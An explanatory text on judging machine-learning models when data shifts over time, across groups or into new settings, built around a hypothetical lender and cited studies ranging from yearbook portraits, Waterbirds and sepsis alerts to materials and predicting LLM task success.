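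Holzinger and Colletti applied this to yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013, Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023 and research preprints from 2000 to 2025. On the portraits, convolutional networks, which build up an image from small local patterns, had the best in-period accuracy and some of the largest decay. Accuracy fell from about 93% to 79% for a large convolutional network, but only from about 69% to 62% for a small plain network, whose design does not encode which pixels are neighbours. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that convolutional networks rely on fine details that distinguish the sexes well in one era but change with hairstyles, clothing and image quality.

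They conclude that the model with the best held-out score is often the least robust in use. Such models do often lose the most accuracy, but users care more about how accurate a model remains, and the convolutional network was still 17 points ahead on future years. Comparing models by decay also favours weak ones, because they have less accuracy above chance to lose. Guessing is about 50% accurate on this task, and the convolutional network lost about 32% of its advantage over guessing, while the small plain network lost about 37%.

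The reviews followed a similar pattern. A small recurrent network, which reads words in order, lost more on later reviews than a network that averages the words, but it still had the lower error on those reviews (0.797 against 0.841). On the preprints, the four main types of model each lost only 2.7 to 3.4 AUC points, but all of them used text representations from RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019. A classifier trained on preprints up to 2005 therefore had indirect access to later vocabulary. This leakage may have made the early decay look smaller.

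### When past decay predicts future decay

The yearbook portraits show that past decay does not necessarily continue. The table gives the average decay in accuracy, in points, for models trained up to 1944 and up to 1978. Negative numbers mean that accuracy was higher on later portraits.

| Type of model | Trained up to 1944 | Trained up to 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 16.7 | −5.3 |
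| Residual network (deeper convolutional design) | 16.2 | −1.4 |
| Plain network | 12.4 | −4.8 |
| Vision transformer | 20.3 | −5.9 |
| Pretrained image model with a new final layer | 21.4 | −4.4 |

Models trained up to 1944 were much less accurate on later portraits, but all five types were more accurate on later portraits when trained up to 1978. One reason is that portraits from 1978 were hard to classify. The large convolutional network scored only 85.9% on them when trained up to that year, compared with 97.1% on portraits from 1944 when trained up to 1944. Perhaps men's and women's hairstyles were more alike in the 1970s. Similarly, Yao and colleagues found that models trained on portraits from before 1970 did better on those from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986.

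The order of the model types by decay also changes over time. Pretrained models had relatively low decay when averaged over all cutoffs, but from 1944 they had the highest of any type. Past decay on this dataset would have been a poor guide to which type would decay least later.

Past decay is a better guide to future decay when the same causes continue at a similar rate. Cai and Ye measured how much the data differed between dates in each of their eight datasets. They found trends and repeating cycles, and periods separated by the same length of time tended to differ by similar amounts. Delivery times followed a weekly cycle and weather a yearly one. For such data, a test is a reasonable guide to later performance if it matches the planned use in season and in the time elapsed since training. But the relationship between the features and the label can still differ between periods with similar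 data, and a model's error can then rise without warning.

Comparisons also need equal gaps. On the Amazon reviews, the decay of the small recurrent network (here, the rise in its error) shrank from 0.283 for a cutoff in early 2014 to 0.121 in 2017, 0.088 in 2020 and 0.064 in 2023. This looks like a model that is becoming more durable. But the first figure averages 19 later half-years and the last covers only one. Holzinger and Colletti therefore also calculate the average score at each fixed gap ℓ,

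F(ℓ) = mean over i of Mᵢ,ᵢ₊ℓ.

A lender that plans to use a model for two years can look up the score at that gap.

### Gradual drift and abrupt change

Under gradual drift, each year differs a little from the last, so a model trained on recent data starts out with data close to current conditions. Yao and colleagues deliberately chose datasets with gradual drift, so a lender should expect less regular results than theirs. After an abrupt change, training on older data can make a model worse.

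Xu and colleagues tested this on flights during the COVID-19 pandemic. They trained three models on flights from March to August 2020, which included the worst of the disruption, and again on flights from July and August alone. They used both versions to predict late arrivals in September and October.

| Model | AUC, trained on March–August | AUC, trained on July–August |
|---|---|---|
| CatBoost (decision trees) | 0.606 | 0.616 |
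| Plain neural network | 0.533 | 0.553 |
| AutoInt (attention-based neural network) | 0.531 | 0.554 |

All three models did better with the shorter window, even though the longer one contained the same months plus four more. In stable conditions, extra data should usually help. The average gain is only 0.018 by these figures, slightly less than the 0.023 that Xu and colleagues state. Because both windows start after the pandemic had begun, the comparison doesn't show what matters most to a lender, which is how much performance a model built in 2019 would have lost in the spring of 2020. A backtest on pre-pandemic data couldn't have measured this either, just as a backtest ending in 2004 couldn't have measured the effect of the mortgage crisis.

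Some abrupt changes come from record-keeping. One of the datasets in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* is a US cancer registry that stores tumour size in one column for diagnoses from 1988 to 2003 and in another from 2004. The training data for a model trained up to 2003 would have no values in the new column, although tumours themselves hadn't changed. Hospitals can often prepare for such a change, because someone has to choose the new format before staff start using it.

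### Why a few test periods say little about the next one

A large test set can still cover few time periods. The flight test included about 58,000 flights but covered only about three days. Yao and colleagues tested on satellite images from two years.

Suppose the lender runs the four backtests from the previous section and finds that AUC on later loans is 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.05 lower than on a random test. The average drop is 0.025, with a standard deviation s of about 0.017. To predict the drop in the next year, the lender has to allow for two sources of error. The next year will differ from the true average, with variance σ², and the average of k past years is itself only an estimate, with variance σ²/k. The total variance is σ²(1 + 1/k). If the yearly drops are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the next one is

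average drop ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k),

where t comes from Student's t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, and allows for having estimated σ from so few years. With four years, t is 3.18 and the margin is about 0.062. The next drop could therefore be anywhere from −0.037 (a gain) to 0.087. With ten years and the same standard deviation, the margin would shrink to about 0.041.

Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the four backtests share training data and may not include a recession. Splitting the data by quarter would give 16 results, but results from neighbouring quarters tend to rise and fall together, so they contain less information than 16 independent results.

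A simpler calculation doesn't assume a bell curve. If the four past years and the next one are exchangeable, each is equally likely to have the largest drop, so there is a one in five chance that the next year will have a larger drop than any the lender has measured. Lowering that chance to one in 20 would take 19 past years, and the lender would have to assume that its oldest loans still resemble the ones it makes today.

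## Measuring performance group by group

A model can do worse next year simply because the lender makes more loans of a kind that the model predicts poorly. To prepare for this, the lender needs to know the model's error for each group of loans as well as on average.

### How an average depends on the mixture

Suppose the groups don't overlap and together cover every loan. If group g makes up a share π_g of the loans and the model's risk within it is R_g, then the overall risk is

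R = Σ π_g R_g.

For the hypothetical lender, the average error rate is 0.8 × 6% for salaried borrowers plus 0.2 × 16% for the self-employed, or 8%. A lender that looked only at this average wouldn't notice that the model is wrong about roughly one in six self-employed borrowers.

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group, here 84%. It is useful because overall accuracy is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. If the model does as well within each group next year as before, its overall accuracy will be at least 84%, whatever the mix of these two groups.

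Researchers often study this with Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land, so a model can do well by recognising the background instead of the bird (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*). In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) trained a standard model and a rebalanced one that drew equally on all four combinations of bird and background. The table gives their test accuracy in percent. The last row is the average of the group accuracies, weighted by the number of training images in each group.

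| Group | Training images | Standard model | Rebalanced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.7 | 96.8 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 77.8 | 89.7 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 57.3 | 85.8 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 93.6 | 91.9 |
| Average, test mixture | | 85.8 | 92.3 |
| Average, training mixture | | 97.0 | 95.3 |

Changing the mixture alone shifts the standard model's average by 11 points and changes which model looks better. The standard model wins on the training mixture but loses on the test mixture. Kumar ran each model only once, so the exact figures could shift, but the gap on waterbirds over land is very large. Dharmasiri and colleagues trained models on different 10% samples of Waterbirds and found that models with similar averages could differ drastically in worst-group accuracy.

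If the lender knows the risk in each group, it can calculate the average for any new mixture, as in the earlier example where an even split gave 11%. This fails if the model's behaviour inside a group changes. Writing the new shares and risks with a prime, the total change is

R′ − R = Σ (π′_g − π_g) R_g + Σ π′_g (R′_g − R_g).

The lender can calculate the first sum on the day the applications arrive, because it needs only the new shares. The other sum depends on labels that won't be available for 12 months. Suppose the self-employed applicants used to be mostly shopkeepers and are now mostly delivery drivers, and the model's error among the self-employed rises from 16% to 22%. The average error across all applicants is then 14%. Of the 6-point rise in that average, 3 points come from the change in mixture and 3 from the change within the self-employed group.

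If the lender had recorded occupations, it could have treated shopkeepers and drivers as separate groups and predicted the whole rise, assuming the error for each occupation stayed the same. Using finer groups turns changes inside a group into changes in the mixture of groups, but leaves fewer loans in each one. A group with no past loans, such as a 13th region, has no R_g to put into the formula.

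The formula works for error rates but not for AUC, which compares pairs of loans, many of them from different groups. A model that gave every loan its region's average default rate would have an AUC of 0.5 within each region, but its overall AUC would be above 0.5 if default rates differed between regions. A lender that uses AUC therefore has to calculate it within each group.

### Small groups and repeated checks

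Suppose one of the 12 regions has only 150 test loans and the model gets 18 of them wrong, an error of 12%. The standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88/150), or about 2.7 points, so the 95% margin is about 5 points. The region's true error could be from about 7% to 17%, which includes the overall error of 8%. Even if the region's true error were exactly 8%, the model would get 18 or more loans wrong in about 6% of samples this size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true error of 12%, the lender would need about 400 loans from the region.

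The lender will probably check more than one group. With 12 regions and eight age bands, it runs 20 checks. If the model does equally well everywhere and each check independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance that at least one group will look bad by luck is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

The simplest correction, called Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of checks, so each check must reach the 0.25% level. The chance of any false alarm then stays at or below 5%, even if the checks are related. But the lender will miss more real problems. In the region with 150 loans, the observed error would have to reach about 14.7% instead of 12.3% before the lender could flag it.

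The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. For each group, the lender calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the group's true error were 8%. It sorts the 20 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most k × 0.05/20, and flags the groups with the k smallest. If the smallest four are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.03 and the rest are above 0.05, this procedure flags three groups and Bonferroni flags one. The limit on false alarms is guaranteed only if the checks are independent or positively related. The procedure usually suits a lender deciding where to look more closely, because a false alarm leads to some extra checking while a missed failure can lead to a year of bad loans.

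### Shrinkage and intersecting groups

Shrinkage estimates a group's error by combining its own results with the average for all groups:

estimate = w × group error + (1 − w) × overall error, where w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

Here s is the standard error for the group, and τ is the standard deviation of the true error rates across groups. The lender can estimate τ² by taking the variance of the observed rates and subtracting the variance expected from sampling error. If τ is 2 points, the region with 150 loans has a weight w of about 0.36, and its estimate falls from 12% to 9.4%. With 2,000 loans and the same observed error, the weight would be about 0.88 and the estimate 11.5%.

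Shrunken estimates are closer to the truth on average, but they can hide a small group for which the model's true error is high. The lender should therefore publish the raw error and its margin next to the shrunken estimate. With only 12 regions, τ is also uncertain.

Groups also intersect, and checking one attribute at a time can miss errors concentrated in certain combinations. Suppose that borrowers are young or old and live in towns or villages, with equal numbers in all four combinations. The model is wrong on 4% of young borrowers in towns and old borrowers in villages, and on 12% of young borrowers in villages and old borrowers in towns. The error rate is then 8% for young borrowers, old borrowers, town borrowers and village borrowers.

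Checking every intersection can leave few test loans in each one. Twelve regions, two types of employment, five age bands and four loan purposes make 480 combinations, with an average of 21 test loans each. The lender can instead choose in advance a few intersections that it has reason to worry about. It can also fit a model of the errors with a term for each attribute and a term for each combination, and shrink the combination terms towards zero unless the data clearly support them.

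### Choosing a model with two cases per group

Small groups also cause problems when developers use them to choose a model. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, created this situation on purpose. For four of their five image datasets, they used 800 images for training and 200 for validation. They gave the images an irrelevant feature that nearly always went with one label. In one dataset, the model had to recognise smiles, and smiling faces usually had a bolder watermark. Each group of images that broke the pattern had eight images for training and two for validation, while the test sets had at least 165.

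On the simplest dataset, a standard model scored 97.5% in validation but 51.1% on a test set with equal groups. Averaging the four groups' validation accuracies, so that each group counted equally, gave 49.7% and revealed the failure. But this average is unreliable when a group is very small. In a group of two images, one lucky guess raises the group's accuracy by 50 points and the four-group average by 12.5. On tissue slides from two hospitals, the group average fell from 75.0% in validation to 55.3% in the test.

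Delzer and Bender then tried several methods to stop a model from using the irrelevant feature, and usually chose the settings with the best group average in validation. For P-ClArC, which removes the feature from the model's internal representation, validation scores were clearly higher than test scores across datasets. On one version of a hair-colour task, relying on validation scores also led to the wrong setting.

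With only two validation images per group, this way of choosing settings favors those that did well by luck. A model that is right on 30% of a rare group has a 9% chance of getting both images right. Among 100 such models, about nine would look perfect on that group if their results were independent. Validation scores were still somewhat useful, since they led to P-ClArC's best setting on the simplest dataset.

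### Groups that nobody recorded

A lender can check only the groups it knows about. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2019) studied cases where one label covers distinct conditions and the model fails on some of them. A "lung cancer" label, for example, covers both solid and subsolid tumours. They found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. They measured these effects by adding the missing subtype labels, searching the model's errors for patterns, and using algorithms to find the subsets.

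Existing records may not identify the groups that matter. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), clinically relevant failures don't always correspond to the metadata developers have. In lending, a broker might coach applicants to overstate their incomes, but the lender's data might not record which broker each applicant used.

Automated slice discovery searches for such groups. A typical method clusters held-out cases by their embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents them internally, and an analyst inspects the clusters with the most errors. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that training encourages a network to discard differences that are irrelevant to the label, such as those between scanners. Clustering can then miss a difference that the embedding has mostly lost, even if it still causes errors.

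Delzer and Bender had mixed results with SpRAy, a tool that clusters images by which parts of them influenced the prediction. It separated the groups almost perfectly on the simplest dataset, but they couldn't get usable groups on the hair-colour task, where the irrelevant feature was gender. On the smile dataset, they used it to assign 30 images to a rare group that had only 10 members, and six of the 30 belonged there.

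Kumar used a simpler signal, flagging training images whose predicted label changed when the image was blurred. This caught 70% of the birds on unusual backgrounds, but 293 of the 462 flagged images came from the common groups. The flagged set may be good enough for rebalancing the training data, but it is a poor basis for measuring how badly a model does on the rare groups.

### Testing whether a slice is real

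A search through many clusters will always find one that looks bad. If the lender divided 5,000 loans at random into 50 clusters of 100, with a true error of 8% in each, the worst cluster would typically show an error of 14 or 15%.

The cleanest check is to search half of the held-out data for a high-error cluster, fix the rule that assigns loans to it, and measure the error on the other half. If there are too few loans to split, the lender can randomly shuffle the model's errors among the loans, repeat the whole search, and record the error of the worst cluster. After 1,000 shuffles, it can see how often chance alone produces a cluster as bad as the one it originally found.

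A slice is also more convincing if it reappears with a different embedding and if an analyst can describe it. The lender can then collect new loans that fit the description, such as loans from one broker, and check whether the model fails on those too.

### Auditing with few labels

Labels can be expensive, for example when a doctor has to check each answer, so auditors often label a few cases, review the results, and decide where to look next. Ordinary significance tests aren't valid when used this way. An auditor who recalculates a p-value after every case and stops at the first one below 5% will eventually find one, even if nothing is wrong.

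Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, treat the audit as a series of bets. The hypothesis under test is that the model reaches a target accuracy in every group above a minimum size. Suppose the target is 90% and the auditor suspects a group where accuracy is only 70%. The auditor starts with a stake of 1, picks a case at random from that group, and multiplies the stake by

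probability of the result at 70% accuracy ÷ probability of the result at 90% accuracy.

A wrong answer multiplies the stake by 0.3/0.1, or 3, and a right answer by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If the true accuracy is 90%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78, which is 1, so the auditor can't expect to gain. This holds whichever group the auditor chooses next and whenever the audit stops. The stake then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, though three wrong answers in a row at the start would be enough. If it does reach 20, the auditor can declare a failure with at most that 5% risk of a false alarm.

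Zhou and colleagues tried this on a language model pipeline that extracts facts such as housing problems from clinical notes. People had checked 81 notes in 28 categories, and agreement with the pipeline was 88% overall but ranged from 58% to 100% by category. At 88% accuracy, the standard error for 81 notes is 3.6 points, so chance can't plausibly explain the 58%. The automated auditor wasn't given the categories, but it used earlier results to sample mostly from the weak ones. With a target of 83%, the best adaptive test detected the failure more often and with fewer labels than audits planned in advance, except for one that was given the weak categories at the start.

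This kind of audit can establish that some group falls short, but it may not identify the group or estimate its accuracy. The labelled cases can't give the overall accuracy either, because the auditor looked for hard ones. Whether a model passes also depends on the auditor's skill. In simulations where Zhou and colleagues planted a failure, audits planned in advance often missed it and passed the model. A pass is evidence that the model is sound in every group only if the auditor would have found any failure.

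### Accuracy on the line

Developers often compare many models on data from a new source, such as another hospital. In 2021, Miller and colleagues described a pattern called accuracy on the line, in which the models that do best on held-out data from the original source also do best on the new source. If each model is plotted by its two accuracies, the points lie close to a straight line after both accuracies are transformed by Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, which spreads out values near 0 and 100%. This line can be well below the line of equal accuracy, so a model may lose accuracy on the new source and keep its rank. If the pattern held everywhere, a lender could choose its model by using a random split of its existing data.

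A model with higher average accuracy can still be worse for some groups. Suppose model A is more accurate than model B on old loans, and also on loans from a new region, where A is right on 86% and B on 84%. A could be right on 98% of one half of the new loans and 74% of the other, while B is right on 90% and 78%. A lender that chose A for its higher average would then be using the less accurate model for the second half.

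Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such exceptions in standard benchmarks. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which new-source cases each one got right. They then used an optimisation procedure to search for a subset of these cases, of a chosen size, on which models with higher original accuracy did worse. They tested each subset on models not used in the search. The table gives the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

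| Task | New source | Cases | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal chest X-rays | Another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic comments | Other demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumours in tissue slides | Hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Objects in photographs | Another photo collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumours in tissue slides | Hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
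| Animals in camera traps | Another location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Objects in pictures | Sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the cases and −0.60 over the subset of 55,000. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute such reversals to spurious correlations, features that improve predictions on the original data but worsen them on the new data. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversals, because the correlation was near zero on the cases that models most often got wrong. The correlation stayed positive on random subsets. The reversal was weaker but still present when the search and the test used different model families.

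A correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls rather than how far, so even −0.60 could come with a small drop. It is also uncertain whether the subsets are stable groups, because the same images were used to find and test them, and only the models were new. In the preprint's abstract, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the positive pattern is "often" an artefact of pooling different cases, but in the conference version they write only that it "can be" one.

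Settling this by checking new cases requires a description of each subset. The chest X-ray subset differed from the full set in sex, race and the presence of some conditions. For the photographs, Salaudeen and colleagues asked AI models to describe what set the subsets apart, but the answers, such as "extreme weather conditions", weren't consistent enough to rely on.

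## Leaving out whole groups to imitate a new setting

If a lender's model was trained on loans from 12 regions, the lender can't tell from its error in those regions how it will do in a 13th. A leave-one-group-out test imitates a new region by training the model without one of the 12 and testing it on the one left out, then repeating this for each region.

### The algorithm

1. The lender assigns every loan to a group, here its region.
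2. It sets aside all the loans from one region.
3. It builds a model from the other 11 regions, repeating every step that uses data, including rescaling columns, choosing variables and tuning settings.
4. It tests that model on the withheld region and records the score.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has withheld every region once.

The tuning in step 3 takes so much computing that it is tempting to shorten it. If the lender tunes each model by withholding each of the 11 remaining regions in turn, every setting it tries needs 12 × 11 = 132 fits. Tuning once on all 12 regions takes far less computing, but the settings then depend partly on data from the withheld region.

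The model also can't rely on a column for the region's name, because its training data includes no loans from the new region. It needs columns that mean the same thing everywhere, such as local wages and unemployment.

A 13th region would open in the future, so the lender should combine this test with the out-of-time test. It can train a model on loans issued in 11 regions up to the end of 2022 and test it on 2024 loans from the twelfth. To measure how much of any fall in performance comes from the region being new, it can train a second model on the same number of loans from all 12 regions and test it on the same 2024 loans.

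### Why 60,000 loans count as 12 regions

Suppose the lender says that the model fails in a region if its error there exceeds 10%, and that none of the 12 withheld regions fails. Let p be the chance that a new region, drawn in the same way as these 12, would fail. If the results are independent, the chance of 12 passes is (1 − p)¹². The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which 12 passes would happen only 5% of the time:

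(1 − p)¹² = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22.

A model with no failures in 12 regions could therefore still fail in about one new region in five. The formula doesn't include the number of loans. Lowering the bound to 5% would take 59 regions without a failure. If the model had failed in one of the 12 regions, the bound would be 34%.

More loans make each region's score more precise, but they don't show how much regions differ. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true error rates across regions, σ² the variance of the error on a single loan, G the number of regions and m the number of test loans in each. The average error over the regions has variance

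τ²/G + σ²/(Gm).

With 12 regions, 5,000 loans in each, an average error of 8% and τ of 2 points, the standard error is 0.59 points. Ten times as many loans would reduce it only to 0.58 points. The formula for a random split would give 0.11 points for 60,000 loans, because it assumes that future loans come from the same 12 regions.

The error in one new region is harder to predict than the average error. If the lender uses the same interval it applied earlier to yearly falls, with 12 regions in place of four years, the margin is about 4.6 points, so the model's error in the 13th region could be anywhere from 3.4% to 12.6%.

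All these figures assume that the new region comes from the same population as the other 12. But lenders tend to start where they know the customers and expand later to places they know less well. When they do, the bound of 22% is too optimistic. The 12 regions can also provide less information than 12 independent ones would, either because neighbouring regions depend on the same employers or because any two of the 12 models share most of their training data.

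### A sepsis model at a new hospital

Hospitals take on this risk when they buy a model that someone else developed. Epic, a US supplier of electronic health records, used data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems to build a model that warns staff of sepsis. The sample size for a claim about new health systems is three. Even if the model had passed a leave-one-group-out test at all three, the upper bound on the chance of failure at the next one would have been 63%.

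*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Part of the gap in AUC may come from different definitions of sepsis, and a study of one hospital system can't show how common such failures are.

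In 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had revised the model and now recommended that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it. With local training, the model has already learned from the hospital where it will be used. This works only if the hospital has enough past sepsis cases, so a small hospital still depends on how well the model transfers from other hospitals.

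### Withholding families of materials

Researchers looking for new materials have an even stronger reason to distrust random splits, since they often want a material unlike any they already have. Their datasets tend to contain many variants of a few parent compounds. Meredig, Antono and colleagues (2018) point out that after a random split, one variant in the training set works as a "lookup table" for all the variants of the same parent in the test set.

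Meredig and colleagues proposed leave-one-cluster-out testing, which finds the groups from the data. The k-means algorithm sorts materials with similar features into k clusters, and the researcher withholds each cluster in turn. They repeated this for every k from 2 to 10 and took the median score. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual values for a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and for a nearest-neighbour model, which copies the value of the most similar training material.

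| Property predicted | Random forest, random split | Random forest, cluster withheld | Nearest neighbour, random split | Nearest neighbour, cluster withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature at which a material superconducts | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Thermoelectric performance | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Fatigue strength of steel | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.05 |

Under a random split, the random forest barely beats copying on superconductors and steel, so most of its apparent skill could come from finding similar materials in the training data. With a cluster withheld, copying beats the random forest on superconductors. The steel result is less certain than it looks, because the random forest's score varied widely with the number of clusters (standard deviation 0.37).

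Yttrium barium copper oxide belongs to the cuprates, a family that superconducts at unusually high temperatures. A model trained on other cuprates correctly predicted that it would superconduct at a high temperature, but a model trained without any cuprates predicted that it would be a below-average superconductor. A laboratory using the second model to screen candidates would have passed over it.

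Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, got much more favourable results. They ran over 700 leave-one-group-out tests on three databases, withholding materials by chemical element, by row or column of the periodic table, or by crystal symmetry. They mostly predicted formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. On one database of 146,000 entries, they withheld every compound containing a given element. A neural network called ALIGNN reached an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the elements, and the tree method XGBoost for 68%. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means predictions no better than always using the average of the test values.

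The main reason is that most of the withheld groups weren't very different from the training data. Li and colleagues placed the materials on a two-dimensional map based on how a model represents them, and measured how densely the training materials surrounded each test material. They call a test set "statistically" out of distribution if some attribute is distributed differently from the training data, and "representationally" out of distribution if its materials lie outside the region the training data cover. All their groups met the first definition, but many didn't meet the second.

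| Withheld materials | Share within the range of the training data |
|---|---|
| Containing an element from the fifth row of the periodic table | 93% |
| Containing five or more elements | 92% |
| Containing magnesium | 76% |
| Containing oxygen | 13% |
| Containing hydrogen | 13% |

Withholding a whole row of the periodic table still leaves chemically similar elements in the rows above and below. The models can use this similarity if they describe elements by attributes such as electronegativity. A language model that received each element as text, without such attributes, did well under a random split but was the worst of the five models on most withheld elements.

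Leaving out crystals by symmetry made the test data even less novel. A slight distortion can turn a cubic crystal into one of another class, so removing all the cubic crystals still leaves near copies of them in the training data.

The models often failed badly on withheld compounds of hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. For the oxygen compounds, R² was above 0.9 within the range of the training data but close to 0 outside it. In the largest database, increasing the number of training materials from 10,000 to 1,000,000 raised ALIGNN's error on withheld hydrogen compounds fivefold, while its error on a random test set kept falling. A researcher who saw only the random test would have wrongly concluded that more data also improved predictions for the hydrogen compounds.

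These failures were partly systematic. ALIGNN overestimated the energy of hydrogen compounds, but its predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with the true values, so they had some use for ranking. Shoeibi and colleagues found a similar pattern in the LendingClub loans, where the ranking degraded less than the probabilities. In both cases, correcting the error requires some labels from the new setting.

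The density check needs no labels, so the lender could use it on the first applications from a 13th region. It is only a rough guide, because its result depends on the model's representation and the chosen density threshold, and some materials in dense areas still had large errors. Like adversarial validation, it can't detect concept shift.

The two materials studies are compatible. Meredig and colleagues clustered materials by similarity, which makes the withheld materials less like the rest, while Li and colleagues used chemists' categories, which often overlap in the features that matter. The two studies also examined different properties, so the grouping alone doesn't explain the difference in scores.

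### Predicting success on withheld AI tasks

For a large language model, the groups can be tasks, such as chemistry questions or date arithmetic, or whole benchmarks, which are published collections of test questions. A company might want to know whether a model will succeed on a type of task that no one has tested it on. The company can't withhold groups from the language model's training because the developer has already finished it. But the company can train a second, smaller model to predict when the language model will succeed, and leave some groups out of the smaller model's training data.

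Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues did this with a system called ADeLe in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). *Nature* published the study on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). The figures below come from the 2025 preprint.

ADeLe rates each question's demands on 18 scales that run from 0 to "5 and above". Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two are atypicality (how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere) and volume (how long a competent person would need). Each step up a scale means roughly a tenth as many people could answer the question. A nineteenth measure, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, so a multiple-choice question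 with four options scores 75%.

The team used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. To check the ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of items and discussed their larger disagreements until they settled them. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 is usually considered good.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues then trained an assessor for each of 15 language models. Each assessor is a random forest that takes an item's 19 numbers and predicts the chance that the language model will answer correctly. They compared these with two kinds of assessor that use the question's text, one based on averaged word embeddings and the other a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Each entry in the table gives the AUC, followed by the calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and observed success rates. The averages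 give more weight to the more accurate language models.

| What the assessor's training data lacked | Demand scales | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the test items (in distribution) | 0.84, 0.01 | 0.81, 0.03 | 0.84, 0.04 |
| Whole tasks | 0.81, 0.02 | 0.74, 0.05 | 0.79, 0.08 |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75, 0.04 | 0.48, 0.11 | 0.69, 0.12 |

On in-distribution data, the demand scales only match the fine-tuned model's AUC. They outperform it when whole groups are left out of training, probably because a rating for logical reasoning, unlike particular words, means much the same in any benchmark. A model with an AUC of 0.75 still ranks a quarter of positive-negative pairs in the wrong order.

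The 0.48 for word embeddings is worse than guessing, which can be a side effect of withholding groups. Removing an easy benchmark lowers the average success rate in the training data, while removing a hard one raises it, so an assessor with no other information predicts lower success on the easy benchmark than on the hard one. If the team pooled predictions from several withheld benchmarks before calculating AUC, this effect would push an uninformative assessor below 0.5. Calculating AUC within each group, as the lender already does, avoids the problem.

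Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the study, claims about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The nearest figure in the preprint is GPT-4o's AUC of 0.88, which measures ranking rather than accuracy and comes from the in-distribution test. On withheld benchmarks, GPT-4o's AUC was 0.83.

The 15 language models are also old by the standards of October 2026. They range from Babbage-002, which got 10% of the items right, to the December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1, which got 84% right. Their age matters because predictions worsened most for the newer type of model, which reasons at length before answering. For o1, AUC fell from 0.85 on the in-distribution test to 0.71 on the withheld benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute the weaker predictions partly to a shortage of items hard enough to challenge the best models.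 That shortage would be worse for today's models, so the method would need harder items before similar results could be assumed for them.

An April 2026 study applied a related method to coding agents, which are language models that run tools and edit files over many steps. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, give each language model an ability θ_m, each scaffold (the tools and instructions around the model) an ability θ_s, and each coding problem a difficulty β. The chance of success is

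P(success) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ_m + θ_s − β)).

They estimate β for a new problem from its features, including ratings by a language model. When they withheld individual problems but trained on others from the same benchmark, as in ADeLe's in-distribution test, AUC was between 0.76 and 0.84 on four benchmarks. On two benchmarks withheld entirely, the best AUCs were 0.70 and 0.74. A baseline that used each language model's past success rate scored 0.57 and 0.64. A version fitted with the withheld results included scored about 0.91.

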